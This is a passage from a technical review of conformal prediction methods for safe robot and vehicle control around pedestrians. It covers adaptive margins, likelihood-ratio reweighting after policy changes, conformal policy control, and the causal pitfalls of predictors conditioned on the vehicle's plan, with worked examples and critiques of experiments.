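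### Adjusting the decision instead of the region

A large forecast error matters only if it affects what the robot should do. With adaptive regions, one badly predicted pedestrian on the far side of a square can enlarge the margin around everybody. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the prediction region and adjusts the decision itself.

They describe the robot's boldness by a number λ_t. After each decision, the robot observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, for example a penalty for being close to someone, and updates

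λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss. A large loss makes the robot more cautious and a small one makes it bolder. The same counting argument gives, after t steps,

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The constants λ_safe and K come from a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". It requires a level of caution λ_safe such that, if the robot stays at or below it for K steps, its average loss over those steps is acceptable, whatever the other agents do.

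A safe decision always exists for prediction regions, because an infinite region cannot miss. One also exists in a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, where a conveyor belt slows down when a robot arm drops too many items, since a stopped belt causes no failed grasps. In a crowd, this is doubtful, because a robot that stands still can't prevent a pedestrian from walking up to it, and the condition has to hold for every possible sequence of human movements. In the abstract, Lekeufack and colleagues promise guarantees "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever", but this condition is an assumption about the world, and specifically about how people react. They acknowledge later in the paper that a safe decision may not exist and that establishing one requires knowledge of the application.

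The test used a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians on a campus from above. The robot chose smooth paths that balanced progress towards its goal against distance from people, and the update adjusted the weight given to that distance. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. With the three larger step sizes, the robot reached the goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest, it took 20 seconds and collided. A robot with adaptive prediction regions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested, including zero.

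Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons for the collisions that occurred when the robot used adaptive regions. Sometimes the regions grew too late for the robot to swerve. At other times they grew so large that the robot found no path and stood still, and pedestrians ran into it. Collisions of the second kind are partly an artefact of log replay, since real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot.

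The comparison covers one scene with one start and one goal, so it is weak evidence about which method is safer. It does show that the average distance from the nearest person, which the method controls, was a poor measure of safety. A robot that ignored people came within 16 cm of someone, which counted as a collision, yet its average distance was 4.06 m. That was twice the target and slightly more than in the successful runs, which averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 m.

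*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) extends the same bound on average loss to several agents without a central controller. It combines the update with control barrier functions, which restrict a robot's inputs so that it stays within a safe set of states.

### Correction after the error

All these methods detect that a margin was too small only after someone has left it. This is a serious problem when a reaction is brief. If a pedestrian jumps back as a car approaches, the first large error occurs when the car is already near, and the margin may widen only after they have passed each other. Even a fast update may come too late for the car to stop. With the level at 0.1 and 20 steps per second, three misses make the region infinite within 0.15 seconds, but a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² still needs 10 m to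 stop.

In their favour, these methods need no model of the reaction, whereas Huang and colleagues' method relies on a simulator. An adaptive margin responds to whatever errors occur, including those from reactions no engineer anticipated. It is most useful when a reaction lasts or recurs. If everyone in a busy square hurries past the robot, the errors from the first few people widen the margin for the rest. Protecting the first person who reacts to a new policy, whom the margin helps least, requires some estimate of the reaction before the encounter, which methods with a guarantee for each episode also use.

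*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2026) plans the long route with a global planner that has a distribution-free guarantee. It uses adaptive conformal prediction only in a local planner, which corrects for inaccurate forecasts as the robot moves.

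## Old data reweighted for a new policy

Adaptive margins respond to people's reactions only after those reactions have caused forecast errors. Sometimes the engineer already has recordings of the reactions she is worried about. If the old controller usually slowed down at the crossing but occasionally kept its speed, a few of her recordings show how pedestrians respond to a car that keeps its speed. She can give those recordings more weight before she installs a policy that slows down less often.

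*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to reweight old data without losing the coverage guarantee. The method weights each calibration score in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the recording is under the new distribution than under the old one. This ratio must be known or estimated accurately from other data.

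### How the weights change the margin

Let w_i be the likelihood ratio of recording i and w_new that of the next encounter. Recording i then receives the share

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N + w_new).

The margin is the smallest q for which the scores up to q have a total share of at least 1−α. The next encounter's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If all the ratios are equal, the method reduces to the usual quantile rule. If the next encounter's share is larger than α, the margin is infinite.

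Suppose the engineer has 100 recordings. In 80 of them the car slowed down, and the forecast errors were all below 0.5 m. In the other 20 the car kept its speed, and the errors were 0.55 m, 0.60 m and so on up to 1.50 m. For α = 0.1, the usual rule sets the margin at the 91st smallest error, 1.05 m. Under the new policy, the car keeps its speed in half of all encounters. If people respond to each manoeuvre as they did in the recordings, this margin covers only 77.5% of encounters.

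Recordings with a slowing car are now less typical, so each is weighted by a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of the others by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weights in each group add up to 50. The weighted rule gives a margin of 1.35 m, whatever the car does in the next encounter. Coverage rises to 92.5%, and the engineer has calibrated for the new policy without having to drive under it.

### Why the pedestrians' behaviour cancels

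In a real encounter the car makes many decisions, and people respond to each of them. Let s_t be the situation at time t, which includes the car's state and everyone's positions. The probability density of a recorded encounter under the old policy π is

p(s_0) · ∏ π(u_t | s_t) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, u_t),

where the product runs over all time steps. The last factor describes how the scene develops after the car applies the input u_t, including how the pedestrians react. Nobody knows this factor. But it also appears in the density under the new policy π', so it cancels when we divide one density by the other:

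w = ∏ π'(u_t | s_t) / π(u_t | s_t)

If a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.7 when the car brakes in a certain way, the 0.7 is a factor in the density of the data under both the old and new controllers. It cancels when one density is divided by the other, so the engineer doesn't need to know it. She needs only the probabilities with which the two controllers choose their inputs, and she knows these because she designed both controllers.

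This requirement is much weaker than the no-influence assumption. Pedestrians may react strongly to the car, and D(π) and D(π') may be very different, as long as pedestrians respond to a given situation and input in the same way under both policies. The requirement can still fail if residents change their habits once they know the new car.

The method also requires the policy π that the recorded car followed, because the weights divide by π. Street-camera footage with no ego agent has no such policy, so the method can't use the data that made the no-influence assumption convenient. With recordings of human drivers, the engineer would have to estimate π.

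### Predicting several agents after a policy change

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to scenes with several interacting agents. One or more ego agents follow a known old policy up to time H and then switch to a known new one. The other agents keep their policies, which can be unknown, but their actions change in response to the ego agents. The method uses the first H steps and recordings made under the old policy to construct a region that should contain the future trajectories of all agents together.

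Kuipers and colleagues include the ego agents' inputs in the trajectory they predict. The ratio used for the weights then depends only on the known policies, so they can calculate it exactly for every recording. With positions alone, they would have to average over all the inputs that could have led to the same movement, using an estimated model of the dynamics, as earlier work for single agents did. They drop the inputs at the end, which can't reduce coverage of the positions.

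The weight w_new is the one ratio still unknown, because it depends on the inputs the ego agents will choose, and those depend on how the scene develops. In principle, the method would have to test every possible future trajectory with its own weight. Kuipers and colleagues prove that it's enough to use the largest ratio among the trajectories that belong in the region, since a larger w_new puts a larger share of the total weight at infinity and so the margin cannot shrink. To find the largest ratio, they simulate many continuations with a model learned from the recordings. The simulation may miss the true maximum, in which case the region can be too small and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

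In the paper's first experiment, three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents observed each other's positions, so a change in one could affect the others. One agent switched to a policy that chose the action "down" with an additional probability of 10% to 30%. The regions spanned up to 12 steps and had a target coverage of 95%.

Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage even with the smallest change, and lost as much as 20 percentage points across the paper's two experiments. The reweighted regions kept 95% coverage when the additional probability was at most 20%. With larger changes, they also fell below the target, but by much less. Kuipers and colleagues attribute this shortfall to underestimates of the largest ratio. For 12-step predictions, 1% of the regions were unbounded with the smallest change and 5% to 7% with the larger ones. The coverage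 figures count these unbounded regions as successes, even though they leave a planner without a path.

The second experiment used F1TENTH, a simulator of small racing cars, with one ego car and two opponents. Under the old policy the ego car chose a random input 20% of the time, and under the new policies between 30% and 70%. The table shows coverage over four time steps, with the average critical value, which scales the size of the region, in brackets:

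| Random inputs under the new policy | Ordinary calibration on old data | Reweighted old data | Calibration on data from the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3% (1.69) | 95.0% (1.74) | 94.2% (1.69) |
| 50% | 93.9% (1.69) | 94.8% (1.75) | 94.2% (1.71) |
| 70% | 93.0% (1.69) | 95.5% (1.87) | 94.2% (1.77) |

With the largest change shown, reweighting made the regions about 10% wider than ordinary calibration and 6% wider than calibration on data from the new policy. The increase is modest, but the test was easy. Coverage under ordinary calibration was never more than about a percentage point below coverage under calibration on new-policy data. The opponents followed preset racing lines, so they had little opportunity to react to the ego car, and the search for the largest ratio used the true simulator instead of a learned model. Kuipers and colleagues mention that the regions can become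 trivial when the change is too large, but they omitted those results for lack of space.

Both experiments test only prediction, since the new policy was fixed in advance and no planner used the regions to choose its inputs. The old policy produced the first H steps of every test trajectory, so the results describe only the first moments after a switch. If a car has followed the new policy since the start of the drive, the probability of the situations it reaches has also changed, and the weight has to include every decision since the start.

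### What long drives cost

A product of many ratios varies enormously from one recording to the next, even if each ratio is close to one. A few recordings then have most of the weight and the others hardly count. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted recordings that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Suppose the logarithms of the ratios at different time steps are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a large number N of recordings, n_eff is then approximately N · exp(−σ²T) after T steps. With σ = 0.3, the new policy is typically about a third more likely, or a quarter less likely, to choose the recorded input than the old policy was. The value of 1,000 recordings then falls quickly:

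| Time steps | Effective number of recordings |
|---|---|
| 10 | 407 |
| 20 | 165 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.12 |

The last figure comes from the formula; in an actual sample, n_eff can't be less than one. A value near one means that a single recording has almost all the weight. The engineer would need about 1.3 million recordings to have the equivalent of 165 after 100 steps, which is only ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second.

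Steps at which both policies choose their inputs with the same probabilities have a ratio of one, which leaves the weight unchanged. Reweighting is therefore most practical when the new policy differs from the old one only in rare situations or at a few decisions.

### Controllers that leave no overlap

The ratio π'(u|s)/π(u|s) is undefined if the new policy can choose an input that the old one never chose. The old data must therefore overlap with the new policy. *JAWS* (2022) states this condition as absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the old distribution must also have probability zero under the new one. If the car never provoked a particular reaction in the recordings, reweighting them cannot account for that reaction.

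This is a serious problem for MPC because a typical MPC controller is deterministic, so it always computes the same input in a given situation. If the engineer reduces its margin from 2 m to 0.9 m, the new controller steers differently whenever the old margin affected the plan. If the two inputs differ even slightly, the new policy could not have produced the recording, and the recording's weight is zero. After a few steps near a pedestrian, probably no recording has nonzero weight.

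Adding random noise to the inputs creates overlap, and Kuipers and colleagues suggest it as one way to meet the condition, but small noise doesn't help much. Suppose both controllers add normally distributed noise to the acceleration, and the new one brakes harder. The standard deviation of the log-ratio at each step is the difference between the two planned accelerations divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², a difference of only 0.03 m/s² gives the 0.3 from the table. If the new controller brakes 0.5 m/s² harder, keeping the log-ratio's standard deviation at 0.3 would take a noise standard deviation of about 1.7 m/s², which passengers would feel. The recordings must also contain the noise, so the engineer must decide to add it before she collects them.

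### When the new policy depends on the old data

So far the new policy has been fixed before calibration. In safe control it usually isn't, because the policy includes the margin, which is computed from the calibration data. The next encounter then depends on those data, a dependence that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues does not allow.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in protein design in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*. Designers use a model trained on measured proteins to propose a new one, so the new protein depends on the earlier measurements. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift and derives weights that restore the coverage guarantee for one round of design. The guarantee requires that the relation between a protein and its properties stay the same, just as pedestrians' responses must in the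 driving case.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended this to many rounds. They start from the rank argument in a more general form. Suppose we know the values of all n+1 data points but not their order. The probability that value i came last is

P(value i came last) = (sum of f over all orders in which i is last) / (sum of f over all orders),

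where f is the joint density of the data in a given order. For exchangeable data, every value has probability 1/(n+1) and the usual rule follows. For other data, the method uses these probabilities as weights, and coverage is still at least 1−α. The theorem needs no form of exchangeability, only a joint density.

If the ninth recording at the crossing had come last, the engineer would have calibrated without it, found a different margin and installed a different policy. The formula accounts for such changes by using the probability of the whole sequence in each possible order. Twenty data points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and f is usually unknown. In multi-round design, the unknown parts of f cancel, as they did for the pedestrians, leaving only the known probabilities with which the algorithm selects its next query. To save computing time, Prinster and colleagues include only the selection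 probabilities from the last few rounds, so the weights are approximate.

They tested this on fluorescent proteins, using a complete library of measurements instead of running laboratory experiments. When the weights included the last three or four rounds, coverage stayed at the target over ten rounds of design, but it did not with ordinary conformal prediction or the one-round method. Some of the intervals were infinitely wide. In a second experiment, an algorithm chose which data points to have labelled next. Coverage stayed at the target across 70 choices, but fell short with the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès.

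Neither experiment controls anything like a robot or a car, but the problem is the same one that Prinster and colleagues summarize as "To control is to change, but statistics requires consistency."

### A cautious policy as a limit for a new one

These weights give a valid region for whatever policy the data lead to, but they don't determine which policy the engineer should choose. If she estimates the risk of many candidates from the old recordings and takes the boldest one that looks safe, her choice will favour candidates whose risk she has underestimated.

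Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They assume a cautious policy π_0 whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy π' that promises better performance but is untested. Between the two lies a family of policies with a limit β:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π'(a | x), β · π_0(a | x))

Here x is the situation and a is the action. Each action's probability under the new policy is capped at β times its probability under the cautious policy, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. This gives the cautious policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large.

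Suppose the cautious car slows down in 90% of encounters and keeps its speed in 10%, while the new policy would slow down in 30% and keep its speed in 70%. With β = 2, the value for slowing down stays at 0.3, and the value for keeping speed is cut from 0.7 to 0.2. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the car slows down in 60% of encounters and keeps its speed in 40%.

To choose β, the algorithm starts at the most cautious value and raises it step by step. At each value, it calculates the weighted average loss in the recorded data, where the loss could be 1 if the car violates the required distance and 0 otherwise. It then adds the worst possible loss for the next encounter, multiplied by the largest share of the weight that encounter could have. It stops before this sum exceeds the tolerated risk α. In the example, suppose the car violates the distance in 20% of encounters when it keeps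 its speed and in 1% when it slows down. The cautious policy then has a risk of 2.9% and the new one 14.3%. With α = 10% and plenty of data, the algorithm would settle at a β of about 2.7, and the car would keep its speed in 47% of encounters.

The guarantee is about expected risk. If losses lie between 0 and B, then

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, relative to its size, when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and an average change of 5%, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes that the situations come from a stable distribution, that the policies overlap and that the weights are exact. In practice the weights are too expensive to compute, and the program approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture. The experiments therefore test a procedure that the theorem does not fully cover.

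None of the three main experiments involves a robot or a vehicle. The first filters false claims out of medical answers and doesn't change a policy. In the second, an algorithm selects training data from three tables while avoiding records that an artificial rule marks as forbidden. One table describes the kinematics of a robot arm, but the task is only to predict its entries. The method kept violations at the chosen 20%, and in some cases the final predictions were better than without a limit.

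In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences to maximise a synthetic test function modelled on protein design. Without a limit on violations, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. Moderate limits, which tolerated a violation rate of more than 60%, led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high rates are acceptable in this setting because a failed sequence wastes only one evaluation. The results are little evidence of how the method would perform at the one or two per cent that a car would need.

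### From expected risk to high probability

An expected risk of 10% could mean that calibration produces a policy with a 5% risk nine times out of ten and one with a 55% risk otherwise. An engineer who calibrates once and sells a thousand cars with the resulting policy would want to know how likely the 55% risk is.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, therefore require that the risk of the chosen policy exceed α with probability at most δ. They also replace the approximation of the weights. Their program fills a table with the probability that each past policy, and the candidate, would have chosen each recorded action. It then uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, rescaling the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one. The candidate's row contains the weights. This method stands in for the sum over all orders, but it treats the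 past policies as fixed and does not account for how they would have changed in a different order.

The program then estimates how far it may have underestimated the risk. It repeatedly multiplies each data point's contribution to the error by a random number and records the largest resulting error among the candidates. It adds a high quantile of these errors to every estimated risk as a safety allowance, and allows only candidates whose adjusted risk is below α. If there are none, the program uses a fallback policy known to be safe, so here too a cautious policy limits the new one.

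The stronger guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so it is least informative about a car's first drives under a new policy. It also requires that every action have at least some minimum probability, which excludes a deterministic controller, and that the policies used for data collection stabilize over time.

Guo and colleagues ran four experiments, again without robots or vehicles. Earlier data influenced later policies in only two of them, on breast cancer diagnosis and on choosing stocks. The third used a fixed sequence of language models that could decline to answer safety questions, and the fourth again filtered medical claims. In the first three, the high-probability version had the lowest risk of the methods compared and met its target often enough. Its reward was lower for diagnosis and the safety questions, and similar for stocks.

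### A limit on every decision in a drive

In the feedback experiments of both 2026 papers, each data point contains a single decision. In driving, each would be a whole encounter, so the ratios would multiply over its time steps as before. Better approximations of the weights don't remove this problem.

Limiting the ratio can also keep a margin valid without any weights. Suppose the new policy chooses each input at most 1.05 times as often as the old one in every situation. Over 20 decisions, no event can become more than 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as likely. If the engineer calibrates the margin to a 3.8% failure probability under the old policy, it will fail in at most about 10% of encounters under the new one. This holds even if the new policy depends on the margin, as long as the policy stays within the limit for every margin the calibration could produce. The engineer needs 26 recordings for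 20 decisions and about 1,300 for 100, far fewer than reweighting might require.

But the limit allows the new policy to differ only slightly from the old one. If the car kept its speed in 20% of encounters of a certain kind under the old policy, it may do so in at most 21% under the new one.

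## Predictors that take the vehicle's plan as an input

A limit on every decision keeps an old margin valid because the car still drives much as it did before. An engineer who wants to change the driving more than that can give the planned inputs to the predictor, which then forecasts different paths for a pedestrian depending on whether the car brakes or keeps its speed. If these forecasts are good, people's reactions no longer appear as prediction errors, and the margin only has to cover what remains unpredictable.

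Wang, Feng and colleagues built a controller on this idea in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. Their predictor receives

X = (x_0, y_0, u_0, …, u_{T−2}),

which contains the current states of the car and the pedestrian and the car's planned inputs, and forecasts the pedestrian's next T positions. The policy determines which X occur. A car that brakes late, for example, is more often both fast and close. But for any given X, Wang and colleagues assume, the forecast error has the same distribution under every policy. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift.

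### A margin for each region of inputs

If the engineer had many recordings with exactly the planned X, she could calibrate on those alone. Since no two recordings have the same input, Wang and colleagues divide the input space into regions and calculate separate margins for each. Within a region, the new policy may still favour different inputs from the old one. In a region for speeds between 7 and 8 m/s, the car may have driven mostly at 7.1 m/s under the old policy and may drive mostly at 7.9 m/s under the new one.

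To limit the effect of such differences, they assume that the error distribution changes gradually. For any two inputs x and x' in the same region,

TV(errors at x, errors at x') ≤ L · ‖x − x'‖.

This L measures how quickly the error distribution changes with the input, and is unrelated to the constant L in Lindemann and colleagues' safety constraint. If Δ is the region's diameter, the largest distance between two inputs in it, then the error distributions at any two of its inputs are at most L·Δ apart. The recorded errors from the region and the errors there during the drive both come from mixtures of these distributions. The two mixtures are therefore at most L·Δ apart, however often each policy chooses each input.

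By the total-variation bound, the shift can cost at most L·Δ of coverage, so Wang and colleagues add this amount in advance. Their margin is the quantile of the region's recorded errors at the level

1 − γ + L·Δ,

where γ is the allowed failure probability. With γ = 0.1, L = 0.5 per metre and Δ = 0.1 m, the engineer uses the 95% quantile instead of the 90% quantile, and coverage in this region is at least 90% for each look-ahead time.

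Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, this method does not require the old policy's probabilities, and it works with a deterministic controller. The recordings only have to contain inputs from the same region as the plan. Because the guarantee applies to each region, many easy encounters with slow cars can't make up for a margin that is too small for fast ones.

However, the theorem applies to a region chosen independently of the calibration data, while the planner chooses its region using the margins computed from those data. If each region has 19 recordings, the 95% quantile is the largest error, and in about one region in seven it covers less than 90% of errors even before any shift. A planner that optimizes its objective tends to choose regions whose margins are too small by chance.

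### How much data the regions need

A quantile level can't exceed 100%, so L·Δ has to be smaller than γ. With γ = 0.1 and L = 0.5 per metre, every region must be less than 0.2 m across. Suppose the input has only four dimensions, each with a range of 4 m. Cells with sides of 0.05 m have a diagonal of 0.1 m, which is small enough, but covering the input takes 80⁴ of them, or about 41 million. Each cell needs at least 19 recordings for a finite margin, so the total is at least 778 million recordings.

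Using larger cells reduces their number but raises the quantile level, so each cell needs more recordings. The best compromise here is a side of about 0.08 m, which gives 6.25 million cells that need 49 recordings each. The total is still over 300 million recordings, and that is enough only if they are spread evenly across the cells.

Wang and colleagues calibrated on 200,000 samples. Their plans extend ten steps ahead, so the input contains nine planned speeds and the positions of the car and the pedestrian, at least twelve numbers in all. Even dividing each range in half would produce 4,096 regions, with an average of about 49 samples each.

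In their experiments they define regions by the car's speed alone, for example 14 to 15 m/s. If they did not also divide the regions by the car's position, each region contains every position on a 50 m road, so its diameter is about 50 m. With their γ of 0.15, L would have to be below 0.003 per metre. Moving the car ten metres closer to a pedestrian could then change the probability of any error by at most three percentage points, which is hard to believe of a pedestrian who reacts to cars.

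The suggested ways to obtain L are to estimate it from existing data or derive it from physical limits. Estimating total variation from samples is impractical, for the reasons given in the discussion of the bound. Physical limits restrict how far a person can move in a second, but two narrow error distributions can have a total variation distance of 1 even when they are only a few centimetres apart.

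### Pedestrians who switch from yielding to crossing

Wang and colleagues consider gradual change realistic for most continuous interactions, such as a person moving aside for a robot in an open corridor, but they acknowledge that the distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing.

Suppose the error distributions on the two sides of such a switch are 0.8 apart, and the switch happens as the car's position changes by 10 cm. Then L is 8 per metre, and for γ = 0.1 the regions must be less than 1.25 cm across. If the switch is instantaneous, no finite L is large enough.

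One of their suggestions is to use the largest local value of L everywhere. This is safe, but in the example it would make the margin infinite in every region wider than 1.25 cm. They consider it more practical to give each region its own L. Most regions then keep a usable margin, but those around the switch do not, and the car most needs to know whether someone will step out in those regions. Since the assumption only compares inputs within the same region, a boundary between regions could also follow the switch, but the engineer would have to know where people switch.

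Differences between people make the problem less severe. If the distances at which pedestrians stop yielding are spread evenly between 15 m and 20 m, the share who cross changes gradually over those 5 m, and L in the example falls from 8 to 0.16 per metre. This only helps if the predictor can't distinguish these pedestrians, because otherwise its prediction for each one still switches sharply.

### Optimising a plan that changes its own constraints

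In Lindemann and colleagues' controller, the forecasts and margins are fixed while the solver searches for a plan, but here both depend on the plan. The forecast changes smoothly with the planned inputs, provided the neural network uses smooth activation functions. The margin jumps whenever the plan crosses into another region, which standard solvers can't handle.

Wang and colleagues therefore use two loops. The inner loop keeps the margins fixed. It linearizes the car's dynamics and the safety constraint around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new plan. It limits the size of each step so that the solver doesn't rely on the linear approximations where they are poor. The linearized constraint includes the plan's effect on the forecast, so the solver accounts for how a different speed might change the way the pedestrian walks.

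The outer loop then looks up the margins for the new plan. Suppose the car must stay 2 m from a pedestrian, the current plan is in a region with a margin of 0.5 m, and the inner loop finds a faster plan that stays 2.7 m from the forecast position. What happens next depends on the faster plan's own margin:

- If it is 0.9 m, the faster plan is not safe enough. The program rejects it and returns the previous plan.
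- If it is 0.6 m, the faster plan is safe enough, and a larger margin could not allow a better one nearby. The program returns the faster plan.
- If it is 0.4 m, there may be room for improvement, and the program runs the inner loop again with the smaller margin.

The program also stops when a round lowers the cost by less than a set tolerance. It can't go back and forth forever, because each further round must lower the cost by at least that tolerance and the cost has a minimum. The plan it returns respects the margins of its own region, as long as the cautious plan it started from did. In Huang and colleagues' method, the robot may instead follow a plan with margins computed for the previous one.

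### Simulated pedestrians at a crosswalk

Wang and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated 50 m road with a crosswalk. The car drove straight ahead at a speed between 0 and 15 m/s and had to stay at least 2 m from up to nine pedestrians. The pedestrians followed a social force model, in which the vehicle repels them and their destination attracts them. Earlier researchers had validated this model on recordings of real people near a vehicle.

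Each controller drove 200 times. One baseline was a potential field, which treats pedestrians as repelling forces, and the other was the adaptive method of Dixit and colleagues. For the simpler of two vehicle models, the results with one, five and nine pedestrians were:

| Controller | Success rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | 88.5%, 68.0%, 70.0% | 2.8, 4.5, 3.6 m/s |
| Adaptive margins | 97.0%, 92.5%, 93.5% | 9.6, 7.0, 6.4 m/s |
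| Plan as input, margins by region | 99.5%, 99.5%, 100% | 12.5, 8.4, 7.4 m/s |

The new controller was safer and faster than the adaptive one. With five pedestrians, it failed once in 200 runs, while the adaptive controller failed 15 times. It also accelerated and braked much more gently in scenes with several pedestrians, presumably because it anticipated their reactions instead of correcting for them afterwards. With the other vehicle model, which includes air resistance, both controllers succeeded in every run, and the new one was 22% to 31% faster.

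These success rates are far better than the theory guarantees. The controller allows a failure probability of 15% at each time step, so over a ten-step plan the union bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Replanning, and the fact that many forecast errors are harmless, must account for most of the difference. The comparison also changes the margins and the optimisation method at once, and Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the adaptive controller used the plan-conditioned predictor.

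A separate test varied L. With L = 0, which is ordinary calibration within each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. As L increased, the margins grew and the collision rate fell to 0.3%. Larger margins should prevent collisions whatever the reason for enlarging them, so this doesn't show that L·Δ is the right amount to add.

The test of region size is more informative. With larger regions, errors from the many slow encounters diluted those from the few fast ones, so the margin for fast driving shrank and the collision rate rose. This supports using separate margins for different speeds, but it also suggests that L was smaller than the theorem requires. If L had been large enough, the higher quantile level would have compensated for the larger regions.

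Planning took about 100 to 117 milliseconds, compared with 14 to 40 for the adaptive controller. Wang and colleagues consider this fast enough for a high-level planner, although the simulated car chose a new input every 100 milliseconds.

### A car that slows because someone is crossing

The assumption that errors for a given X stay the same has a more basic problem, which neither smaller regions nor more data can solve. X includes the car's future inputs, and in recorded traffic the driver chose those inputs while watching the pedestrian. Consider 100 recorded encounters:

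| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows down | 45 | 5 |
| Car keeps its speed | 5 | 45 |

Only five of the 50 pedestrians crossed when the car kept its speed, so the predictor learns that a pedestrian has a 10% chance of crossing under this plan. But suppose half of all the pedestrians had decided to cross without regard to the car, and the drivers responded to what they saw. If the engineer makes the car keep its speed in every encounter, half of the pedestrians will cross in front of it.

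The no-influence assumption is true in this example. A predictor that ignored the plan would give the correct probability of 50%, while the one that takes the plan as an input predicts that people will wait if the car doesn't slow down. The solver will exploit this error because it searches for plans that move the predicted pedestrian out of the way.

The margin doesn't correct the mistake. When the car keeps its speed, the predictor forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, and this forecast is badly wrong in 10% of the recordings. A margin too small to cover these errors has 90% coverage on the recordings but 50% coverage when the car always keeps its speed.

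Causal theory distinguishes between observing that the car keeps its speed and intervening to make it do so, written do(u). Let π be the policy of the recorded driver and p(y_{k+1} | x_k, y_k) the pedestrian's response to the current situation. The two distributions of the pedestrian's path are then

observing: p(y | x_0, y_0, u) ∝ ∏ π(u_k | x_k, y_k) · p(y_{k+1} | x_k, y_k)

intervening: p(y | x_0, y_0, do(u)) = ∏ p(y_{k+1} | x_k, y_k)

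The two distributions differ only by the factor π. A driver rarely keeps his speed towards someone who has stepped out, so π is small on such paths, and observing that he kept his speed makes them look less likely than they are. In the table, π is 0.1 for a pedestrian who crosses and 0.9 for one who waits, which lowers the probability of crossing from the true 50% to 10%. If the driver's inputs do not depend on the pedestrian, π is the same for every path and the two distributions are equal.

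### Lower errors and false confidence

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on observational data. Given one car's recorded future movements, the network forecast the movements of others up to 15 seconds ahead. The training set contained 19 million traffic scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. The network's average forecast error was about 10% lower than that of a version that was not given the car's future movements.

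Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation. In one of their examples, two cars in neighbouring lanes slow down for a traffic light, and the model predicts as if one car influenced the other. They suggest checking whether a plan is probable enough for the model to forecast its consequences accurately. This check would catch unusual plans, but not the mistake in the table, because the recorded cars kept their speed half the time.

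*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows how such a predictor can lead to a collision. In its simulation, a human driver and a robot car approach the same point from 15 m away, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. Both normally follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, with random variation. The robot, as the slower car, would usually yield, but here it plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

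When Tang and colleagues conditioned their forecast on the robot's plan as if they had observed it, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they made the robot carry out the plan in 10,000 simulated runs, the human sometimes didn't yield or braked much later than forecast, and some runs ended in a collision. The results differed because a slower car that accelerates this hard in normal traffic usually does so after the other car has begun to yield. Tang and colleagues say the conditional forecast describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

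Tests on recordings can't reveal this error, because the recorded cars were responding to the people around them. Tang and colleagues point out that a predictor trained by observing will therefore always score better on such data than one that forecasts the effect of an intervention.

### Keeping later inputs out of earlier forecasts

People can't react to something the car has not done yet, so a forecast for the first second should not depend on what the car plans to do in the third. Tang and colleagues tested for this dependence by dividing a car's recorded six-second future into three parts and measuring how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over all combinations with the other parts.

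Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a well-known predictor, on recorded traffic. The second and third parts of the plan each contributed about a third as much to the forecast as the first, although they should have contributed nothing. The cause was a component that summarised the whole plan before the forecast began. When they blocked the connection through this component, the contributions of the later parts fell to almost zero.

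The usual scores gave little indication that the corrected version was better. Both versions reduced the average distance error by 7% compared with a predictor that was not given the plan. On a score for the whole forecast distribution, the faulty version improved by 13% and the corrected one by only 5%. A benchmark using this score would have ranked the faulty version higher, so Tang and colleagues propose that predictors pass the timing test before they are ranked.

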